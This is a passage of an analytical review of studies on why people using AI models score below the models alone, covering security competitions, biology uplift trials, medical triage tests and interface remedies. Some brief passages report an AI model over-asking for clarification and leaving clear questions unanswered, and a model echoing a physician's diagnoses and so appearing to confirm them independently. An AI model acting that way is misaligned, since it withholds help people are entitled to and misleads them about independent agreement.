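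On average, agent teams solved twice as many challenges as teams that steered by hand, and hybrid teams solved even more. But there were only two agent teams and three hybrid teams. The published averages and ranges imply that the hybrid teams solved 5, 9 and 9 challenges, so one of them did no better than the weaker agent team. One of the 17 hand-steering teams solved 8, more than either agent team.

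Teams also chose their own approach, and those able to build an agent probably already knew more about security and programming, so Xi and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to autonomy. The competition gave extra credit for autonomous approaches, and some teams in the hand-steering group used coding tools such as Cursor, which can itself work as an agent.

The analysis also included only the 22 teams, out of 38, that had at least one valid solution. A team whose agent failed on everything would not appear in the table, so the lowest agent score of 5 doesn't show that agents are reliable.

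The conversation logs fit the idea that people who steer by hand often do little planning. People on the hand-steering teams broke the task into parts in only 18 of 48 conversations and checked results in 19. In 29, the model led the work and the person mainly asked for solutions or next steps. Those 29 conversations averaged fewer than two rounds. A language model labeled the conversations, and human reviewers agreed with its labels on 12 of the 15 they checked.

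### What a skilled person adds

The university competition provides a small counterexample to the idea that people only get in an agent's way. The developers of the best agent went back to the five challenges it had failed and let a person give it hints. This hybrid solved two of them, which would have moved the agent from second place to first.

On one of these challenges, the agent used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen on a machine that had none. A person with experience in reverse engineering told it to stop and examine the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested that it look at more of the program. The agent did the rest. It might have solved one of the two challenges with a fresh attempt and no hints, which nobody tested, but on this one the person clearly got it to abandon an approach that wasn't working.

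Agents can make most of their progress early and then stall. In a 2025 contest between technology companies, a model from Anthropic solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

Strong human teams also had an advantage on hard problems in NeuroGrid, a larger competition with 958 human-only teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the agent teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. The best human-only team solved more challenges than the best team with AI. No agents competed without oversight, so these results can't show how much the overseers contributed.

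Evidence from ordinary programming also favours some human direction. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 professional developers use an agent to fix 33 problems in software they had worked on before. The developers resolved about half, and those who went step by step succeeded more often than those who handed over the whole problem at once. According to a summary in *Agentic Much?* (2026), the main obstacle was the agent's lack of project-specific knowledge, and it did better when developers supplied this.

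These developers had the expertise that a novice lacks, so their success doesn't mean that a novice should also split up a task. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much weaker model than those in the 2026 studies. Kumar and colleagues also caution against generalising from such a small sample.

More recent data suggest that expertise still matters when an agent does most of the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

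Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge of the task. Verified success required firm evidence, such as software passing its tests. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These comparisons adjust for the type and estimated value of the work.

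Expertise here means understanding the problem rather than knowing how to program. People outside software occupations reached verified success almost as often as people in them (26% and 30%). An accountant who knows which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert even if she has never written code. An agent seems able to replace much of the skill needed to carry out a task, but less of the skill needed to define it.

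The gap between novices and others is probably somewhat exaggerated. Claude judged each person's expertise from the same conversation, partly by whether the person corrected Claude or Claude corrected the person, so a session that went badly could make someone look like a novice. Anthropic also sells the product, but a finding that novices succeed less often does little to promote it.

### Handing over a task and dividing it

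A person who delegates a whole task and states the goal properly can match the agent's score but not beat it. To beat it, she has to do some part of the task better than the agent or step in where it would fail. The meta-analyses found better joint results when people and AI handled different parts, and the hybrid teams may also have benefited from dividing the work this way.

Dividing a task this way requires knowing who is better at each part. The reverse-engineering expert could see that the agent was wasting time on a program that would never run. A novice might have encouraged it to keep trying, or in another case interrupted an approach that was about to work. Novices will usually do better to leave technical decisions to a strong agent.

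She may still be able to help outside those decisions. In the robot experiment, people with no robotics background learned to nudge the ball home with a handheld controller. Neither the teams' programs nor Claude's could bring it back automatically, and a researcher with more robotics experience had to write one that did. That team would have done best to let Claude connect the sensors and write the software, and have a person handle the final approach to the ball.

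The library volunteer also knows things that aren't in her files. She may remember that the building closed for repairs in March, or that a school visited every Tuesday after the library started opening in the evenings. She can tell the agent this at the start and let it clean and join the data. She can then ask which days it removed and check them against her memory of when the sensor was broken.

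## Fourth explanation: the two scores are not comparable

In the first three explanations, a person wastes a model's help through lost information, misplaced trust or poor direction. A sceptic can argue that part of the shortfall arises because researchers measured the person and the model under different conditions. Suppose researchers give several models a clean prompt and report the best score, while the person gets a PDF, an hourly wage and no hint about which model to consult. The reported model score could then be higher than the person's even if she used the model sensibly.

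Unequal conditions can also favour the person. In several of these studies, people could search the web and work for hours, while the model answered in one go. To tell whether the comparison exaggerates the shortfall, one has to check which side each condition favours.

### The conditions of the biology study

The biology experiment by Zhang and colleagues is a good place to do this, because it found large shortfalls and treated people and models differently in many ways.

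| Condition | Tests affected | Effect on the measured shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Best model set against the average person | MBCT, LAB-Bench | Larger |
| Hourly pay with no bonus for right answers | Short questions | Probably larger |
| Models received questions in the scoring format | Short questions | Probably larger |
| Only ten people took part | Short questions | Uncertain in either direction |
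| People had web search and up to several hours | All | Smaller |
| Some questions were available online | HLE, LAB-Bench | Smaller |
| Refusals counted as zero | Long-Form Virology | Smaller |
| Only people received the key research paper | Long-Form Virology | Smaller |
| People's prompt lacked a section | Long-Form Virology | Unclear |

The choice of model probably matters most. On the molecular biology test (MBCT) and LAB-Bench, the human scores are averages, while the model scores appear to be the best model's. A novice doesn't know in advance which model will do best. If she copied one at random, she could expect only the average model score, which may be much lower. On HLE, the best model scored 21.1%, while the models averaged 10.7%.

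A sceptic can fairly point out that there was no shortfall on the human pathogen test, where both scores are averages.

Choosing the best model after seeing the results also tends to inflate its score through luck. If five models all had a true accuracy of 45% and each answered 40 questions once, the highest score would be about 9 points above that on average. The real effect would be smaller, because models tend to fail on the same questions.

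Still, a novice with access to several models could do better than pick one at random. She could ask them all and submit the answer most of them gave, which usually scores higher than a typical single model's answer. But she would need to ask the right ones. Participants sent a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only 11% of participants ever used Claude Opus 4. If the best model on a test was one few people used, some of the shortfall comes from which model people chose rather than how they worked with it.

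The small number of participants makes the scores uncertain, though it doesn't favour either side. If one assisted novice answered each of the 40 MBCT questions, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed 24 points about one time in 45. On LAB-Bench, with 28 questions and an 18-point gap, it would do so about one time in six. These rough estimates treat all the answers as independent, but the same ten people answered all the questions, so one unusual participant could move several scores. One control participant mentioned drawing on past laboratory work, which is odd for a novice. That experience would make the uplift look smaller but wouldn't affect the shortfall.

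Most of the people who answered the short questions were staff paid $28 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a protection against cheating, since control participants gained nothing by secretly using a model. But the lack of a bonus also gave assisted novices little reason to spend another half hour working out which of two models was right. Someone with a personal stake in the answer might try harder and score higher. ChatBench did pay for correct answers, though only ten cents each, which is a weak incentive, and GPT-4o still outscored its users in four of the five subjects.

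The models received each question directly in the format that the scoring software expected. People received a PDF and had to get the question into a chat tool, read a reply in prose, and decide which statements to tick. This gave them more chances to make a mistake.

The strict scoring then magnified any difference in accuracy. Suppose a question has five statements, an answer counts only if all five are right, and mistakes on different statements are independent. Someone who judges 76% of statements correctly would get about 25% of the questions right, and a model that judges 87% correctly would get about 49%. These are roughly the scores on the MBCT, so a shortfall of 24 points on questions could come from a difference of 11 points on statements. Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that gives partial credit, the number of changes needed to turn an answer into the correct one, and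 assisted novices did better than controls on it at every checkpoint. Comparing assisted novices with the models on this measure would show how much of the shortfall comes from the strict scoring.

### Advantages that people had over the models

The test conditions also put the models at a disadvantage. On the short questions, the researchers gave them a plain prompt without worked examples and apparently no tools, while the assisted novices had web search and plenty of time. With better elicitation, the models would probably have scored higher. The best model still outscored the assisted novices on LAB-Bench, which includes questions about searching databases and recalling the scientific literature, where web access should be a clear advantage.

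These advantages may explain why the assisted novices won on HLE. A few participants found HLE and LAB-Bench questions posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting HLE data early because of this, and for LAB-Bench they asked participants not to look at the answers. Any answers participants found would have raised only their own scores, and two such answers could account for the whole lead over the best model. Even without leaked answers, web access may have helped the novices more than the back-and-forth with a model, which Zhang and colleagues credit for the win.

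The comparison between people and the average model on Long-Form Virology, the 13-hour problem, favoured people so heavily that it is almost meaningless. Two of the four models refused most or all requests. If both had scored zero throughout, the average of the four could not have exceeded 50%, even with perfect scores from the other two, whereas assisted novices scored 53.4%. Counting a refusal as zero makes sense for judging what a model offers an ordinary user, who may meet the same refusal, but it is a poor measure of what the model can do.

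People also had two hours to study the key research paper before starting, while the models had to search for relevant literature themselves. This probably disadvantaged the models only slightly, because they had web access and consistently found suitable papers. In the last of the six parts, the researchers accidentally left a section worth three of the ten marks out of the people's prompt, so they graded people on the other seven marks and the models on all ten. Whether this helped or hurt the models depends on how well they did on the three extra marks.

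So none of the problems with Long-Form Virology can explain the shortfalls on the MBCT and LAB-Bench. Those two comparisons could still have favored the models if the effects of comparing people with the best model, paying them by the hour and using a format convenient for the models outweighed the people's extra time and tools.

### When the format understates the model

A test's format can also make a model look less capable than it is. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. In the test, the model had to choose one letter, use only the information in the message and ask no clarifying questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* examines how much these rules affected the result.

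In the paper's initial experiment, models scored 6.4 points higher with natural messages than with the rigid format. In one asthma case, when the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 picked emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they answered in their own words, all three recommended emergency care every time. Two Claude models got the case right in both formats.

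The researchers had used language models to help write that experiment's cases. In a revised version of the paper, they ran 60 cases from the original study through six models, varying the wording and the answer format separately.

| Answers in the accepted range, in % | Model chooses a letter | Model answers freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8 | 80.6 |
| Patient's wording | 84.4 | 78.7 |

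This time, natural messages gave the lowest score when the model answered freely and the highest when it had to choose a letter. The researchers therefore withdrew their earlier claim that natural interaction restores the models' performance. The results better support the conclusion that the format can raise or lower a score.

The difference was less than 6 points overall but much larger on the four cases with an unambiguous emergency. In those cases, the models underestimated the urgency 17% of the time with the original prompt and 50% of the time with the patient's wording and free answers. The second rate is about the same as the published rate for ChatGPT Health, and it fell to 21% when the models answered the same messages with a letter.

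All the apparent errors in the free answers fell into the category "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". These answers usually advised being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if, for example, a blood test came back high. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted each free answer into a category, with instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it. A doctor reviewed a sample of 23 answers, including many difficult ones, and rated 20 as safe.

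Most of the free answers (60%) made the advice depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. A patient at home could have replied, but the test ended after one message, so the models got no credit for asking. Their scores may therefore be lower than they would be in a real consultation, which would make any shortfall in users' scores look too small.

The models wrote new answers for each format, so the study can't show whether they gave different advice or the scoring treated similar advice differently. The four emergency cases also cover only two conditions, asthma and a complication of diabetes.

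The same conversion from advice to category may have lowered people's scores in the Oxford trial. A user who reads that she should be seen today, and should call an ambulance if her breathing gets worse, must then decide which of five levels of care that means. The model working alone chooses the level itself.

### Tasks that a model cannot do alone

Researchers could fix all of these problems by giving both sides the same prompt, time and tools. A deeper objection is that they can score a model alone only on tasks that people can put in writing and the model can complete on a computer. The studies that report a shortfall therefore all use tasks that don't need a person. Laboratory work needs someone to handle the cells, so a chatbot alone would score zero.

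*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on such work. The researchers, most of them from Active Site, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were in biological fields, so they were not as new to the subject as the ten people in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

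Participants worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. The tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure an amount of RNA. Participants received safety training but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

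Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. The researchers then randomly gave 77 people access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

| Task | Internet only, % successful | With models, % successful | Ratio | 95% interval |
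|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6 | 81.8 | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Cell culture | 55.3 | 68.8 | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| DNA assembly | 18.4 | 15.6 | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Virus production | 11.8 | 18.2 | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 6.6 | 10.4 | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| Cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production | 6.6 | 5.2 | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance. Four people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five without. These results show no sign of uplift, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to succeed. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

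The strongest result for a single task was in cell culture, where the difference of 13.6 points narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% compared with 62.5%). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so this result deserves some caution.

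To get a more precise estimate, the researchers combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By this estimate, a modest benefit is more likely than none, and access is unlikely to make success more than about 2.6 times as likely on average.

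People with models also got further on tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the liquid-measuring exercise into 22 steps, and the model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. They estimated the probability of a real benefit at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The count of 21 overstates the evidence because the steps overlap. Anyone who completes the last step of a task has also completed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to carry through to later steps. The early steps are also easy ones, such as reporting a start on the task or requesting any materials.

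### Two readings of the laboratory result

Models that beat experts on written questions about virology did little to help novices do related work by hand. Hong and colleagues offer two interpretations, which can both be true.

One possibility is that benchmarks overstate how useful a model is to a novice. Experts write the questions in technical language, and answering them doesn't require anyone to keep cells sterile or recognise healthy ones under a microscope. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure teaches things that a written description leaves out. Over the eight weeks, the people with models also became less convinced that the models were helping, while the people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

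The other reading is that the novices didn't get as much help from the models as they could have. Some hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped a model identify a problem. If so, better training or a better interface could produce much more uplift with the same models.

Hong and colleagues' results are inconclusive about whether people who used the models more were more successful at cell culture. They estimate that each standard deviation of additional use raised the odds of success by 39%, with an interval from a 29% reduction to a 173% increase. They take the lack of a significant effect as evidence against a simple link between use and success, but people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit.

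DNA assembly, the task on which the model group did slightly worse, doesn't fit a simple division between knowledge and manual skill. Participants had to analyse sequences and choose the right fragments and reagents, which can mostly be done on a screen. In the transcripts, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate as people without models.

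The trial didn't test the models alone on this part of the task, which researchers could have done by giving them the target sequences and the full inventory. It therefore can't show whether the novices' mistakes came from weak models or from poor elicitation. If the models had chosen correctly in such a test, the novices' mistakes would suggest poor elicitation, whereas if the models had chosen wrongly, the novices could hardly have done better by copying them.

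*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two biology studies, concludes that models are lowering the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. The overall contrast between the studies supports this. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy rose about three and a half times with models, while in the laboratory trial an average improvement of more than 2.6 times is unlikely. But the participants, tasks and time available all differed, and a person with eight weeks to learn can make up for not having a model in ways that a person with 90 minutes can't.

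The results for individual tasks also don't fit well with the commentary's conclusion. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find cell culture hard, since people usually learn sterile technique from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Far fewer managed DNA assembly, which involves a large share of work done on a computer.

The commentary also describes a novice who uses a model to design a protocol and then has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. She would no longer be limited by her manual skills, as people in the trial were, and the model's score on written tasks would become relevant again. Neither study tested this arrangement.

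### A smaller laboratory experiment

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory which suggests that the benefit may be larger. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a common exercise in molecular biology. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 completed all the stages, compared with one of the five without it.

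With groups this small, chance would produce a difference at least that large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped people who were stuck, which makes it harder to say what the model contributed. After two attempts, four of the five people with o1 had succeeded. The paper gives three of five for the control group, but its description of the individual attempts adds up to only two successes.

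The researchers' observations are more informative than the counts. In early trials they used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, and it often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. This stopped when they switched to o1, but people then complained that its detailed replies slowed the work down. A written benchmark would miss both problems because it does not involve the equipment in the room or count the time a novice spends reading.

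Newer models have since overtaken those used in both experiments. Participants in the larger trial got access to GPT-5 only partway through, and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since models, interfaces and people's skill at using them will all improve.

### How much of the shortfall survives

A real shortfall on the MBCT is likely, though it is probably smaller than the best model's 24-point lead. If the average model scored 10 points below the best one, as on HLE, a novice who copied a model at random would still have beaten the assisted novices by about 14 points. Better pay and a more convenient format might have narrowed the gap further, but the novices already had more time and more tools than the models. The evidence from LAB-Bench is weaker, because chance could account for much of an 18-point gap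 on so few questions. The tie on the human pathogen test suggests that even similar tests do not all show a shortfall.

Experiments in other fields avoid some of these objections. The dermatologists who used CORA scored 5 points below the assistant, even though they answered the same questions in the same format and the researchers didn't choose the best of several systems. In ChatBench, users of GPT-4o scored 7 to 21 points below the same model in four subjects, although the ban on copying the question made their task harder. Unequal conditions can explain part of a large shortfall, and perhaps all of some small ones, but not why people fall behind when the conditions are nearly equal.

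None of this applies to laboratory work. A model's 49% on written questions about molecular biology sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many novices could complete an experiment with its help. For written questions, Zhang and colleagues could find out more directly how much of the shortfall is real by using the message logs they kept to compare each novice's answers, question by question, with those of the model she had relied on most.

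## Changes to the interface that have been tested

If novices lose points because they leave out facts or misjudge the replies, a better interface should recover some of those points without changing the model. Researchers have tried making models ask questions before they answer, changing whether the person or the model answers first, adding explanations, and training the users. With each of these changes, the user still decides on the final answer instead of handing the whole task to an agent. Most of the tests used physicians or simulated users, and few compared the result with the model's score when it works alone.

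### Models that ask before answering

A person who doesn't know which facts matter can still supply them if asked, but assistants often ask too late. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* opens with an example from July 2026, in which a user told ChatGPT about vomiting and possible food poisoning. ChatGPT replied with a long list of home remedies and warning signs, and only at the very end asked four questions, including one about major medical conditions. A patient with diabetes who had skipped her insulin could have needed a hospital, but she might have stopped reading before she reached that question.

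The researchers then tested a short instruction that the model receives before the conversation starts. It tells the model to begin with the few questions whose answers are most likely to change how urgent the case seems, warn patients about dangerous plans, recommend a level of care, and write a summary that the patient can read to a clinician. The test used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with four scripted patients whose vague first messages could hide a serious condition.

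In 9 of the 12 conversations without the instruction, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything, compared with none of the 12 with it. Ten of the conversations with the instruction also produced a summary for a clinician, and none without it did, although this mostly shows that the models followed the instruction.

A scripted patient mentions her diabetes in the third message whatever the model asks, so the researchers also had a language model play the patient and answer only the questions it received. The diabetes came up before a prearranged message revealed it in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. These numbers are too small to show that the instruction made things worse, but it clearly didn't solve the problem. The models asked questions earlier but still didn't ask the one that would have revealed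 the diabetes. They would have known what to do with the answer, because all of them recognised the danger once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin.

No real patients took part, and real patients might ignore the questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a series of four studies of a Google health assistant, suggests that whether people answer depends on how the assistant presents its questions. In the first study, a prototype asked questions for four turns before giving any answer, and all ten participants responded. In the second, the assistant answered immediately and also asked questions, but its replies were long and the questions didn't always appear in the same place. Only one participant in ten answered them directly, and another thought they were rhetorical.

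The final version showed its questions in a separate column from the answer. In the fourth study, 130 people in the United States tried it and an ordinary assistant on their own health questions. The final version asked a specific question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary assistant, and its conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 5.0 turns instead of 3.3. Participants found the final version more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference for which to use next time. The study didn't measure whether anyone reached a more accurate conclusion, so it can't show that asking questions reduces the shortfall.

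### Training models for longer conversations

Developers usually train a model on how good each reply looks by itself, which favours a complete answer over a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for where it leads. At each point in a training conversation, the model proposes a reply, and a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward is the average score of these possible continuations, and the score of each conversation is

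task success + interactivity − length penalty

The reward combines task success, such as the accuracy of the final answer to a maths problem, with another language model's rating of interactivity and a penalty that grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write. A question can receive a higher reward than a premature solution, because the user's reply may lead to a better final answer.

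The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and tested it with simulated users. Its accuracy on hard maths problems was 11.0% before training, 12.5% with a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions, and 16.5% after training. The share of its programming solutions that passed their tests rose from 9.3% to 11.0% with the prompt and to 13.0% with training. The published improvement of 18.5% is a relative gain over the prompted model, averaged over three tasks. On these two tasks, the trained model scored 4 and 2 percentage points higher than the prompted one. The main results don't include the model's score when given the complete problem in a single message, so they don't show how much of the loss the training recovered.

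Training also made the model ask for clarification when it didn't need to. On a test that mixed ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. But it failed to directly answer 28% of the clear ones, compared with 4% for GPT-4o.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 paid online workers write documents with one of the assistants. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the untrained one. The workers rated the quality of their own documents, so the ratings are weak evidence that the documents were better.

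Gains with simulated users also may not carry over to people. For *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained the same small assistant with several kinds of simulated user. One was a language model told to act like a user. This is the usual method, and it tends to produce cooperative, well-organised messages. Another was trained on messages that real people sent to chatbots, and its messages were ambiguous and left out information. The researchers then had 283 people compare the assistants on writing tasks. Participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-played user to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the more realistic user 58.1% of the time.

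Suh and colleagues used a different model from CollabLLM and scored the conversations differently, so their study was not a repeat of it. On a benchmark of real requests, the assistant trained with the realistic user had no significant advantage over the other on maths or coding. However, the benchmark supplied a fixed conversation and scored only the next reply, so an assistant had no chance to ask for a missing fact and then use it.

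In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict how the user will respond to a draft and to revise the draft accordingly. Adding this prediction reduced the replies users had to write by 8% on coding tasks and 17% on writing tasks, and improved performance.

Current models often gain little from conversation. In *MT-PingEval*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) had models play cooperative games in which each player has information the other lacks. The models often did no better over several messages than when one summarised what it knew and the other acted immediately. People succeeded about as often as the models but wrote less. A novice who already has the whole task in writing will therefore probably do better to paste it in than to wait for the model to ask for details.

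### Seeing the model's opinion first

The physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues scored 16 points below GPT-4 alone. They may have held on to their first impressions, but as Sánchez points out, the trial did not test this. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases and scoring to test a different way of working.

Researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to list its own diagnoses, compare them with the physician's, and comment on where the two agreed and disagreed. A facilitator showed participants how to paste in the whole case. Twenty-seven physicians could see the model's answers before forming their own. Another 43 had to write down their answers first, then paste them in with the case and decide what to change.

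| How the physicians worked | Average score in % | Points below the model alone (87%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 75 | 12 |
| Own answer first, then the model | 82 | 5 |
| Model's opinion first | 85 | 2 |

The abstract gives the model's own score as 90%, which appears to be the median rather than the average. Neither group that used the model scored significantly below the model alone. The researchers scored only 30 of the model's own answers, so a small shortfall could still be real, though much smaller than the 16-point shortfall in the earlier trial.

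It is hard to say what closed the gap, because everyone who used the model got both the prepared instructions and the demonstration of pasting, and no group used ordinary GPT-4. The participants were also more experienced with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The model's own score came from the same prepared version that the physicians used, so its prompt was no longer better than theirs. This would reduce the measured gap even if physicians trusted the model no more than before.

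Physicians may benefit less from the model's opinion if they see it after making their own assessment. The overall difference of 3 points between the two groups could easily be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). But physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment. Everett and colleagues suspect that a model's opinion is more persuasive before physicians have finished their own assessment. If so, showing it first reduces undertrust but worsens overtrust, because wrong opinions would become more persuasive too.

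### Committing to an answer first

Writing down an answer before consulting the model should protect people from a persuasive mistake, because they have to consider the evidence before the model can influence them. After physicians in this group of the trial consulted the model, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%, so answering first did not prevent all harm. Some of the improvement may have come from a second look, since nobody reconsidered their answers without the model.

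This order also let the physician influence the model. The model had instructions to analyse each case before considering her answers, but it didn't reliably follow them. In 14 of 29 sampled cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's. When the model went first, its list included all three diagnoses from a physician working on the same case in only 1 of 29. A physician might therefore take the model's agreement as independent confirmation when it was partly repeating her answers. An interface could avoid this by withholding her answers until the model had produced its own, though the trial didn't test such a design.

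Physicians who had to answer first spent an average of 57 seconds longer per case, on top of about ten and a half minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant. It rose to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not always followed the procedure. All six were in the group that had to answer first, which suggests that some people will skip this step if they can.

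About 95% of the physicians in each group said they would use the tool in their daily job, although people who volunteer for a study of AI probably like it more than most. A third of those who committed to an answer before seeing the model's opinion never discussed the case with it beyond the required exchange, compared with 11% of those who saw its opinion first. They all still changed at least one answer.

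Lay people in ChatBench did about as well with the model whether or not they had first tried each question themselves, so committing to an answer first didn't remove their shortfall either.

### Showing confidence or explanations

The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from displaying an AI's confidence, although a novice who can't judge an answer might still use an estimate of how likely it is to be right. ChatBench only simulated the gain from users judging better when to trust the AI. Everett and colleagues suggest that future designs might use well-calibrated confidence, meaning confidence that matches how often the model is right.

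There is more evidence on explanations, but it is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues link explanations to larger uplift, but don't report the same association when they compare people using AI with whichever performs better alone, the person or the AI. Explanations may therefore help people without bringing them up to the model's level. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. It adds that people defer to an AI more when its answers are harder to check, as they usually are for novices.

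The dermatologists were more likely to follow CORA's advice, whether right or wrong, when they thought a citation supported it. An aid like this can still raise accuracy if the model is usually right when it disagrees with the physician. CORA was right and the physician wrong in 171 decisions, and the reverse was true in 48. If a new display made physicians follow right and wrong advice each 10 percentage points more often, they would gain about 17 right answers and lose about 5.

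A novice using a strong model would have even fewer right answers to lose, but the same display would lower accuracy if the model were weaker than its user. Designers therefore need to know how the model compares with its users before they make it more convincing. Even if the model is stronger, they may decide against doing so if the few extra mistakes are dangerous.

### Training the users

A course could teach people to give the model the whole problem and to judge its replies better. The Lahore University of Management Sciences reports a randomized trial with 58 physicians in Pakistan. Those who used GPT-4o averaged 71% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those who used conventional resources.

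*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a preprint that appears to describe the same trial, says that all the physicians had received training in AI beforehand. The 28-point uplift therefore measures what access to the model adds for trained physicians and can't show how much the training contributed. Goh and colleagues found an uplift of only 2 points with physicians who had no such training, but the physicians in Pakistan also had more room to improve, since the unaided group in the earlier trial scored 74%.

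The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues has the same limitation, because everyone in it took the four-hour course on language models. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to give everyone the same model and train only a randomly chosen half.

Sánchez reports that wrong advice can mislead even trained physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which physicians took a 20-hour course in AI literacy and were then randomly assigned to receive either error-free or erroneous advice.

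Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) use short prompts to discourage physicians from accepting an AI's mistakes (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). This could backfire for a novice using a strong model, because most of the answers she learned to doubt would be right.

Feedback may work better than general warnings because it shows people when their own judgement is better than the model's and when it isn't, but the experiments that Berger and colleagues reviewed are not yet enough to establish this.

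In the table below, only the rows on the order of work and on explanations include a comparison with the model alone.

| Remedy | Loss addressed | Best evidence | Tested on | Remaining shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ask first | Missing facts | Advice before any patient answer fell from 9 of 12 conversations to none (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*) | Simulated patients only | Not measured; models still missed the diabetes |
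| Questions in a separate column | Missing facts | Users found the assistant more helpful (*Towards Better Health Conversations*) | Lay people | Not measured |
| Training models for long conversations | Missing facts and premature answers | Accuracy on hard maths of 16.5%, compared with 12.5% for a prompted model (Wu and colleagues) | Simulated users; real people only for writing | Not measured |
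| Model's opinion first | Undertrust; may worsen overtrust | 85%, compared with 75% without the model (Everett and colleagues) | Physicians only | About 2 points, not significant |
| Own answer first | Overtrust | 82%, compared with 75% without the model (Everett and colleagues) | Physicians; lay people in ChatBench | About 5 points for physicians, not significant; up to 21 for GPT-4o's users in ChatBench |
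| Explanations or citations | Undertrust; can worsen overtrust | Larger uplift when the AI explains its answers (Vaccaro and colleagues) | Experts and non-experts | About 5 points for the dermatologists using CORA |
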